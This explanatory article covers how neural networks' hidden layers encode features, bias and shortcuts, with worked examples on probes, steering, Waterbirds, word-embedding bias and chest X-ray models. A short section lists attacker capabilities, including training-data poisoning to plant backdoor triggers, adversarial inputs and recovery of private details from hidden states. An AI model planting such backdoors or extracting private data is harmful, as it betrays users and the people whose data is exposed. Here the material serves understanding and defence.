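# Hidden-layer vulnerabilities in neural networks: how internal representations carry bias and exploitable weaknesses

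## Hidden layers, features and the ways they can fail

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word, through a series of stages. Each stage turns one list of numbers into another. The stages between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts the network's internal settings, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The numbers in the hidden layers acquire their meaning as a by-product of this training, without anyone specifying it. A network that learns to find pneumonia on chest X-rays may therefore also encode the patient's age in its hidden layers, even if nobody intended it to.

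A hidden-layer vulnerability is a weakness in the numbers a network computes between its input and output. Some of these weaknesses arise unintentionally from unbalanced training data. Attackers can exploit others, such as a trigger planted during training or private details that an outsider can extract. The tools for studying them come largely from interpretability research, which tries to work out what networks learn and how they arrive at their answers.

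### What a hidden layer computes

Take a single unit in a hidden layer. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (the "bias", which has nothing to do with social bias) and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. *Deep EHR* (2017), a survey of neural networks for medical records, gives essentially this rule:

$$h_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

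A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose the previous layer supplies 2 and 1, the weights are 3 and −4, and the constant is 1. The total is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, so the unit outputs 3. If the second input is 2 instead of 1, the total drops to −1, so the unit outputs 0.

The outputs of all the units in a layer form its activation vector, or hidden state, which is a list of numbers for one input. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, ends in a vector of 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B works with vectors of 4,096 (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). A language model produces a vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

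In transformers, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running vector, the residual stream, instead of replacing what was there. Information from an early layer can therefore persist to the end, whether or not later layers use it. An activation vector may thus contain what Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call "leftover" information in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This possibility causes much of the difficulty in interpreting hidden layers.

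### Features as directions

A single number in an activation vector often has no one clean meaning; the same unit may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents, as *directions* in the space of activation vectors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) has "furriness" as its example: an input that scores high along the furriness direction is one the network treats as furry. On this picture an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum,

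$$h \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, the same for every input, and $a_i$ is the strength of that feature in this particular input.

In a three-number example, the furriness direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, and the "indoors" direction is (0, 0, 1). A photograph of a cat on a sofa produces the activation vector (3, 4, 2). Its furriness is the projection of this vector onto the furriness direction, calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 5. The same operation gives 2 for "indoors". Multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results recovers the original vector, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). A lizard on the same sofa might produce (0.3, 0.4, 2), with a furriness of 0.5. In both vectors, furriness is spread across the first two entries.

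The other feature did not affect the furriness reading because the two directions are at right angles. Adding a third feature, "outstretched", with direction (0, 1, 0) and strength 1, changes the vector to (3, 5, 2) and raises the furriness reading to 5.8, although the cat is no furrier. This unwanted activation is called interference. It occurs because the feature directions overlap, which is unavoidable in a layer that represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition).

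With only three features in three dimensions, the network's features can be read along different directions from the ones it writes along, which avoids this problem. Projecting onto (1.67, 0, 0) gives a furriness of 5 both before and after the cat stretches, because that direction is at right angles to both of the other features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same point with a pair of features for "cat" and "happy". The best direction for detecting a feature may therefore not be the direction to push along to change it.

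Word arithmetic was an early inspiration for the idea that networks represent features as directions. In some language models, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests a gender direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong claim, that networks represent *all* their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent *some* that way. The strong claim has known counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which suits a property that repeats. The weak claim is much safer but hard to refute. Lee and colleagues argue that any statement about a linear feature is well defined only for a given model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset, so a direction that works in one layer of a model may not work in the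 next.

### Tools for reading and editing a hidden layer

A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that researchers train on activation vectors to predict some property of the input; *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea as a way to examine intermediate layers. The probe learns a weight for each entry of the vector and a constant, and outputs a score $w \cdot h + b$. To judge it, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Say a probe for "over 65" gives two older patients 0.9 and 0.4, and two younger ones 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible old–young pairs, three come out in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. (The AUC takes no account of how rare the positives are. With a rare enough target, a detector with an AUC of 0.9 can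 still raise mostly false alarms.)

The **difference between two groups' means** gives a candidate direction for a property without a classifier. Researchers average the activation vectors for inputs with the property, do the same for inputs without it, and subtract the second average from the first. If formal letters average (3, 1, 1) and casual ones (1, 1, 1), the candidate direction for formality is (2, 0, 0). The subtraction keeps everything on which the two groups' averages differ, so if the formal letters also happened to be longer, some of that direction may reflect length.

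**Steering** means changing the vector and observing the effect on the model's output. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and lets the rest of the network run. With the formality direction above and $\alpha = 1.5$, the vector (1, 1, 1) becomes (4, 1, 1). If the model then consistently writes more formally, that is evidence that the direction influences style, but weaker evidence of how it does so. Barez and colleagues caution that steering along one direction may change several features at once, and that a direction that works on one task or model may fail on another.

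**Concept erasure** goes the other way and takes a property out. In its simplest form it removes the part of the vector that lies along a probe's direction $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For the cat on the sofa, with furriness 5 along (0.6, 0.8, 0), the formula subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 2). The furriness reading is now zero and the "indoors" reading is still 2. If the network's answers get worse after the edit, the erased information probably mattered to them. Unchanged answers are weaker evidence that it didn't matter, because the network may store a second copy elsewhere or compute the answer another way. In real networks, erasure can also leave traces of the feature behind or damage neighbouring features.

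A sparse autoencoder can find features that nobody expected, whereas probes and mean differences start from a property that somebody has already thought to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, turns the vector into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to rebuild the vector. In the standard version, training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the total size of the strengths, which favours describing each input with few features. For example, a dictionary of twelve directions might rebuild (3, 4, 2) as 5 times entry 7 plus 2 times entry 11. Researchers (or another model) work out afterwards that entry 7 represents furriness by looking at the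 inputs on which it is strongest. Training the autoencoder again may produce a different dictionary that splits up the same activity differently.

### Encoded, used, harmful

When a probe recovers patients' ethnicity from a hidden layer, there are three separate questions to answer: does the layer encode ethnicity, does the network use it, and does any harm result? The probe's success alone does not show that the model is biased.

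A layer encodes a property when someone can recover it from the activation vector better than chance. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) adopt this definition for demographic groups in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, and point out that whether a layer meets it depends on the evaluation data as well as on the model. A layer can encode group membership in this sense even if it represents only disease. For example, suppose a disease affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and a network's hidden layer holds a single number, 1 for sick and 0 for healthy. If the groups are equal in size, guessing "A" for every 1 and "B" for every 0 is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

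A network uses a feature when changing or removing the feature changes the answer. A layer can also encode something the network never uses. Suppose the activation vector has two unrelated entries and the final step reads only the second. A probe can recover the first entry perfectly, yet changing that entry has no effect on the answer. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) states the general proposition that a readout may recover a state even though forcing the state to different values leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes the problem to the separation between the network and the probe. Researchers train the network first and the probe afterwards, so the probe's accuracy reflects what is in the vector, not how later layers use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore advises treating probes as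 a source of hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by intervening.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also warns that parts of a hidden layer can influence the model's answer even when a probe recovers little from them, so a failed probe does not rule out a problem. A successful intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does, a distinction Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers remove one component, others can partly compensate, so the observed change combines the effects of the loss and the compensation.

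A model can use demographic information without causing harm, as when it uses age to estimate the risk of a heart attack. Establishing harm requires evidence about consequences. One kind of evidence is a subgroup gap, a difference in error rates between two groups of people. Another is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid bearing on it, and that makes the model less reliable when the data change. Parikh and colleagues consider demographic shortcuts a serious threat, but they argue that the ability to recover group membership does not by itself explain unfair performance.

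Encoding private information in a hidden state can be enough to cause harm, even if the network never uses that information. For example, a patient loses privacy if the hidden state reveals their identity to an outsider.

### What an attacker needs

Some failures happen without an attacker. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a company that adds images from a game engine to the training data for a self-driving car's roadside detector. The engine draws every roadside with the same texture, so the detector learns that texture and fails badly in a real car.

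Deliberate attacks require some kind of access. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists six capabilities that an attacker may have. They include control of training data, control of the inputs after deployment, control of the model's own parameters, and query access, which means being able to submit inputs and see the predictions. For weaknesses in hidden layers, a slightly different grouping is more convenient:

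| What an attacker needs | Where the weakness comes from | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (there is no attacker) | Correlations in the training data | The network relies on a shortcut, or errs more often for one group |
| Control of the input | Features that overlap, or one feature with a large hold on the answer | An adversarial example: a slight change that a person would disregard makes the model err. Or an input that switches an internal feature on or off |
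| Control of some training data | Examples that the attacker has planted or altered | A backdoor: a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input |
| Sight of the hidden states | Vectors that hold more about the input than the answer reveals | An outsider recovers private details |

The rows overlap. A backdoor attacker must plant the trigger during training and present it later, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. Attackers can also plant a backdoor in other ways, such as tampering with the training code or the model's parameters.

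Attacks also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, and can calculate which changes to an input will change which features. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the system's responses to queries, and gray-box attackers fall in between. NIST regards black-box attacks as the most practical because they use the same interface as ordinary users. White-box access is a very strong assumption, used mainly to test a system against the worst case.

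## How a correlation in the training data becomes a hidden feature

Training a classifier means reducing its average error over a set of labelled examples. The usual error for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and the average over all examples is the loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes every weight in small steps, each time in the direction that lowers the loss. For a yes-or-no question, the slope of the loss with respect to the final-layer weight $w_j$ on feature $j$ is

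$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)\,a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the feature in example $i$, $p_i$ is the network's probability of "yes", and $y_i$ is 1 if the right answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The weight rises when the feature is strong in examples where the probability of yes is too low, regardless of why the feature accompanies the label.

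Earlier layers receive the same signal, passed back through the network, so they learn whatever features help the final layer. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) that most pictures labelled "tench" (a freshwater fish) in the photo collection ImageNet also show a fisherman holding the fish. A hidden feature that detects hands therefore lowers the loss on those pictures, just as one that detects fins does.

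### When the shortcut is the better predictor

Suppose a network answers a yes-or-no question from two cues, and yes and no are equally common. A valid cue points to the right answer in 90% of the training examples and a shortcut does so in 95%. Given the label, the two err independently. The best way to combine such evidence is to add log-odds, so that a cue that is right with probability $p$ gets the weight

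$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

with a plus sign when it points to yes and a minus sign when it points to no. The valid cue's weight is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and the shortcut's is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Whenever they disagree the shortcut wins, so the network always follows it. It scores 95% overall and 0% on the examples where the shortcut misleads. The valid cue still has a weight, and it moves the network's confidence between 68% (when the cues disagree) and 99% (when they agree), but it never changes the answer.

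Suppose the network now has three valid cues, each right 90% of the time and independent of the rest. When all three are right, their combined weight of 6.59 exceeds the shortcut's 2.94. If one is wrong, their net weight falls to 2.20, which is less than the shortcut's. Where the shortcut holds, the network errs only if all three valid cues fail at once, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. Where the shortcut misleads, all three have to be right, so the accuracy is 0.9³ = 72.9%.

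The network's overall accuracy is 98.6%. A network that ignored the shortcut and took a majority vote of the valid cues would score 97.2%, whether or not the shortcut held. Training for average accuracy therefore favors the shortcut, even though it lowers accuracy by 24 points on the twentieth of the examples where it fails and raises it by less than 3 points on the rest. But if the network is used where the shortcut is right only half the time, its accuracy drops to 86.4%, while the majority vote still scores 97.2%.

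### The pull of simple features

In this example a cue's weight depends only on how often it is right. Real networks also show a simplicity bias, meaning that gradient training tends to learn simple features and can ignore more complex ones that predict the label equally well or better.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate two classes using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one cut, with all the positives on one side. A "five-slab" feature, in which the classes alternate in five bands along a line, needs four. They trained networks on data in which both kinds of feature predicted the label perfectly, then shuffled the values of one kind among the examples to see whether accuracy fell. Shuffling the linear feature reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all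 the complex features had no effect, even when there were 249 of them and only one simple feature. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since those trained without the simple one reached 100% accuracy.

Shah and colleagues found the same thing with images. They stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph, always pairing 0 with a car and 1 with a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. In a further test, the simple feature was right 95% of the time and each complex feature was always right. Small networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%. Under the log-odds rule, a feature that is never wrong should get unlimited weight, but these networks gave the complex features almost none.

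These are artificial datasets, built to make the effect visible. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) provides more natural evidence. It reports that networks classifying textures often learn from a few low-frequency components (broad, smooth variation across the image), even though the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predict better.

Researchers have several explanations for the bias towards simple features, which may all be partly right. One is gradient starvation. Once a simple feature has brought $p_i$ close to $y_i$ on most examples, the factor $(p_i - y_i)$ in the slope is close to zero, so there is little gradient left to increase the weights of features that take longer to learn. Shah and colleagues proved that one-hidden-layer networks have the bias on a particular dataset, and Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later proved it with a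 more general definition of a feature in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. But gradients can't fully explain the bias. Optimisers that use no gradients also favour simple solutions, possibly because far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complex one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that even networks with random, untrained weights show the bias, apparently because of nonlinear functions such as the ReLU.

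*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner favors the rule that takes the fewest total bits to describe and to correct on the training examples. In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, so correcting its mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example. A valid but more complex rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and is always right, so it needs no corrections. The shortcut takes fewer total bits up to about 3,100 examples, after which the valid rule takes fewer. Without the shortcut, the alternative is guessing, which takes 1 bit per example to correct, so the valid rule takes fewer total bits after only 1,000 examples. A learner with 2,000 examples would therefore find the valid rule if the shortcut were absent but ignore it if the shortcut were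 present, which is the pattern Shah and colleagues saw.

On a partly synthetic benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found that as the training data grew, networks switched features in the order that optimal compression predicts. More data should therefore help against a simple shortcut that is sometimes wrong in training. It won't help if the shortcut is right on every training example, and it can do harm when the unreliable cue is more complex than the reliable one.

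Removing simplicity bias altogether would be undesirable. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a large body of work that credits this bias with helping networks generalise to new data.

### Waterbirds and the last layer

The shuffling experiments show which features the network relies on for its answer, but not whether the neglected features are missing from the hidden layers or present but unused. Much of the work on that question has used a dataset of birds.

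In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with photographs of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the training images the background matches the bird, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a standard ResNet-50 classifier had an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Such a failure barely changes the average, because a group that makes up 1.2% of the images can lower it by at most 1.2 points.

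Sagawa and colleagues trained on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. At first this helped only moderately, raising worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. The network had enough capacity to fit every training image, including the 56 in the rare group, so the worst group's training loss was already close to zero and could do little more to improve the network. Adding a strong penalty on large weights prevented this and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. With the same penalty, training on the average loss did much worse than before, at 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit every image and fit the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

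Many researchers took failures like this as a sign of poor hidden features, to be fixed by retraining the whole network. Kirichenko and colleagues checked by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background:

| Training images in which the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy with ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
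| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network trained without mismatched backgrounds could recognise the birds almost as well as the others when the images had no background.

That suggested a repair that requires little retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues froze the network, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new linear classifier to the frozen activation vectors, using a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. In such a set the background is right half the time, so its log-odds weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. (Their starting point was higher than that of Sagawa and colleagues.) For hair colour in celebrity photographs, where blond men are about 1% of the data, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. The hidden layer did not change, so it must already have encoded the valid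 features, but the old last layer had given them too little weight.

The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on mismatched pairs, yet a linear probe could still identify the lower image if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. The probe identified cars and trucks well only if the top digit sometimes disagreed with the label in training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) has since reported evidence in networks' top-ranked components that they do learn to recognize the vehicles.

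When a network classifies objects by texture instead of shape, the last layer is only part of the problem. Retraining just the last layer on images with scrambled textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images produced a share of 81.4%.

Researchers found in 2023 that retraining the last layer improved worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that ordinary training pulls each class's activation vectors together around the majority group, and that using held-out data avoids this. Their measurements didn't support the idea. The gains came mainly from better group balance, which some methods had introduced indirectly by balancing the classes or by giving more weight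 to examples that the first network got wrong. When the held-out data had the same group balance as the training data, retraining brought no improvement. The log-odds example gives the same result, because a shortcut that is still right in 95% of the new data gets the same weight as before, 2.94.

Waterbirds is still in use, for instance in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026). *HSFM* (2026) assumes that the fault often lies in the decision rule on top of the features. Some newer methods need no group labels, including the one in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), which reaches a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% on the standard version of Waterbirds and 83.0% when every training background matches the bird. Small differences between methods call for some caution because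 the dataset contains mislabelled birds. The researchers also put the shortcut in the dataset themselves and could name it, which is rarely true of medical images, where a network may pick up on a hospital's metal marker.

### What word embeddings take up from text

A correlation in text can become a feature without human labels. A word embedding assigns each word a vector based on the words that appear around it. In word2vec, a popular method, the network's only hidden layer computes this vector.

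Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They subtracted the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" and projected the names of occupations onto the result. "Homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist" came out at the "she" end, and "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher" at the other. They also generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to X as he is to Y" and showed each one to ten crowd workers. At least half of the workers judged 29 of the analogies to be stereotyped, among them nurse–surgeon. (They accepted 72 as appropriate, such as queen–king.)

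Embeddings place "nurse" closer to "she" than to "he", even though "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse". That is probably because writers tend to mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected. Simple counts of neighbouring words would therefore miss the association between "nurse" and "she", but embeddings capture it because they compare all the contexts in which words appear.

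Gender also affects the similarity between words that are gender-neutral by definition. "Receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. Such indirect links are one reason subtracting that direction can hide a bias without removing it.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned the idea into a statistical test. It takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (say, two groups of names), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (pleasant and unpleasant words). The association of one word $w$ is its average cosine similarity to $A$ minus its average cosine similarity to $B$, where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

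$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' average associations, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname*{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname*{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname*{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

Caliskan and colleagues applied this to GloVe, an embedding trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. European-American names were more closely associated with pleasant words than African-American names were, with $d$ = 1.41 out of a maximum of 2. The same vectors also held accurate information. Across 50 occupations, a word's association with female terms correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that job in the United States. An earlier version of the paper, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics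 derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), concludes that we should expect even an unbiased algorithm to produce bias, because it extracts the regularities in its data. On this view, prejudice is a regularity with bad consequences, and nothing in the vectors alone distinguishes it from other regularities.

The effect size $d$ is easy to misread because it measures only the difference between two groups, relative to the standard deviation. Suppose one group of names has an average association of 0.10 and another 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then $d$ is 1.6, a large effect, even though both groups are associated with pleasantness. *ML-EAT* (2024) found this pattern in the age test of Caliskan and colleagues, where $d$ was 1.21 in favour of young people's names but old people's names were also associated with pleasantness.

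The result also depends on which words are tested. When *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods* (2026) applied the test to Icelandic embeddings, one word list for gender, mathematics and art gave an effect of 0.02, and a revised list gave 0.90. These tests show what the vectors encode, but whether that harms anyone depends on the system that uses them. Bolukbasi and colleagues offer only a hypothetical case in which a search engine ranks John's web page above Mary's for a query about computer science students.

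### Following features back to a known corpus

The web is too large for anyone to read, so it is hard to tell which texts a learned association came from. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) was an early attempt to trace such associations to their sources. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) took a more direct approach by training a small language model on a corpus people know well: 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen, George Eliot and the Brontës.

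The model has eight layers, and Mahran and Simbeck trained a sparse autoencoder on each. They wrote 665 short prompts, labelled them with eleven concepts such as "male", "marriage" and "wealth", and looked for dictionary features that were active mainly on prompts with a given concept. They found 4 selective features in the first layer and 147 in the seventh. The clearest one responded to "male", with an average precision of 0.74. Most were much weaker, averaging between 0.22 and 0.27 in each layer. Average precision is 1 when every prompt with the concept ranks above every prompt without it, while guessing gives a score roughly equal to the share of prompts that carry the concept.

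Many features responded to two concepts, and the pairs resemble the plots of the novels. Gender, family and marriage clustered throughout the network, and in the last layer marriage was strongly linked to wealth and society but only weakly to love. Mahran and Simbeck think this matches literary scholarship on the period, when marriage was largely an economic matter.

The corpus is the model's only source of text, so whatever it encodes about marriage must have come from there or from the prompts used to test it. The two sources are hard to separate. A prompt such as "His wife" carries the labels for marriage, male and female at once, so a feature that responds to wives will appear to link the three concepts whatever the novels contain. Repeating the analysis on a model trained on different books would help show which links are particular to these novelists. Mahran and Simbeck also didn't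 test whether changing the features changes the generated text, so their results don't establish whether the model uses what it encodes.

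## Encoding, use and harm in chest X-ray models

Researchers have measured demographic information in hidden layers most thoroughly in chest X-ray models. Hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays with the patient's age, sex and, in some cases, race. Most of the studies below use MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a hospital in Boston, or CheXpert, from Stanford. The models estimate the probability of findings such as an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) or fluid inside them (edema).

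In 2022 Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues reported in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging* that neural networks could recognise patients' self-reported race from X-rays and CT scans. Expert radiologists can't do this, or at least aren't trained to. *Drop the shortcuts* (Wang, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs of 0.80 to 0.99 for these networks, even on low-quality images. Gichoya and colleagues also froze a network trained to detect disease and could predict race from its hidden layer, even when race and disease were poorly correlated.

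Other studies had found that X-ray classifiers miss disease more often in Black patients. The network's encoding of race might explain this disparity, but showing that it does requires separate evidence that the network encodes race, that this encoding influences its diagnoses, and that the influence makes them less accurate for some groups.

### From encoding to use

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, questioned whether encoding a protected characteristic means that a model uses it to detect disease. They pointed out that two tasks can draw on the same entries of a hidden layer and still be unrelated, because each task weights the entries differently.

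Suppose the layer holds two numbers. Their sum is the network's disease score, and their difference reveals race. Patients at (3, 1) and (1, 3) both get a disease score of 4, but the differences are 2 and −2. A probe trained on this layer would learn the weights 1 and −1 and predict race perfectly. The network's final step has the weights 1 and 1, so race has no effect on its output. In another network, race and disease might lie along the same direction. The final step would then have to use both, and a probe would still predict race.

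Glocker and colleagues also found a problem with how earlier studies had measured harm. The groups in those studies' test sets differed in age and in how often they were ill. In CheXpert, for example, 41% of White patients' scans show pleural effusion, compared with 33% of Black patients' scans, and the Black patients are five to eight years younger on average. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test images to even out such differences, the gaps in true and false positive rates shrank but did not disappear.

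### Turning the encoding of age up and down

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encodes age and measured the effect on its fairness. To a network that detects effusion, they added a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same hidden layer. During training, they multiplied the gradient from this second output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the hidden layer to encode age more strongly, and a negative one less strongly. They used 25 factors and trained five networks with each.

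They then trained a linear probe for age on every network. Guessing the average age for everyone gave a mean error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age reduced this to 6.4. The probe on an ordinary effusion network had an error of 11.9 years, so the network encoded age, but not very precisely.

Brown and colleagues measured unfairness by fitting curves of the true and false positive rates against age and averaging the steepness of the two. They converted a steepness $s$ into a relative difference in performance over $\Delta a$ years with the factor $e^{s\,\Delta a}$. For instance, a steepness of 0.02 gives $e^{0.2} = 1.22$ over a decade, or a difference of 22%.

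If networks use age as a shortcut, those that encode age more strongly should be less fair. In the original data, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), patients with effusion were only about three years older than those without, and the rank correlation between age encoding and unfairness was weak but statistically significant, at 0.22. Brown and colleagues then removed some older patients without effusion and some younger patients with it, which widened the age difference to 11.2 years. The correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant relationship.

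Networks that encoded age equally well, with probe errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, differed widely in how much their performance varied with age. The average performance difference per decade of age was 1.6% for networks trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data.

Brown and colleagues ran the same test for race and cardiomegaly on CheXpert and found evidence of a shortcut, with a correlation of 0.47. Some of the networks in that experiment were fairer than the original and just as accurate. In a skin-disease classifier, however, unfairness did not vary significantly with age encoding, even though the classifier encoded age strongly, its acne patients were 18.6 years younger than its other patients, and its performance on acne differed by up to 53% per decade. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes of the unfairness, such as acne that looks different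 in older patients, or poorer labels. The evidence against a shortcut is fairly weak, though, because the correlation for acne was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data.

### Thousands of networks and new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, looked for the same relationship on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training algorithms, twelve settings per algorithm and three random starts. They measured how much error rates differed between subgroups, using the errors most likely to delay treatment, which were missed disease or, for the label "no finding", a false all-clear. The gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

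Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation between encoding strength and gap size was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (air around the lung). The authors read these correlations as a sign of demographic shortcuts, though they note that a network may encode an attribute without using it.

A network could also produce this pattern by using age legitimately. Suppose effusion affects 10% of younger patients and 50% of older ones, and a faint shadow is twice as common in patients with effusion as in those without. For a younger patient with the shadow, the odds of effusion are 2 × 10/90, or a probability of 18%. For an older patient they are 2 × 50/50, or a probability of 67%. A network that flags everyone above 50% will catch the older patients who have both effusion and the shadow but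 miss the younger ones, even though both probabilities are correct. If the network couldn't tell the patients' ages and the groups were equal in size, it would give everyone with the shadow a 46% probability and miss the effusion in both groups. So a network that encodes age better can have a larger gap between age groups in missed disease without relying on anything invalid.

Their data contain a hint that this matters. Among networks for "no finding", those with smaller error gaps between age groups tended to have larger gaps between those groups in calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies), with a correlation of −0.85.

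Their other main result is that fairness at one hospital does not always carry over to another. Several training algorithms closed the gaps on the Boston data with little loss of accuracy. But in five of the sixteen combinations of task and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Yang and colleagues therefore compared ways of choosing a network using only the Boston data, and tested the chosen networks in 42 settings from five outside datasets. On average, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps in these settings than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston.

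Moving a model to images from another hospital can create a gap in error rates between groups if the change affects one group more than another. One network trained on CheXpert gave false all-clears at almost the same rate for women and men. On the Boston images, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

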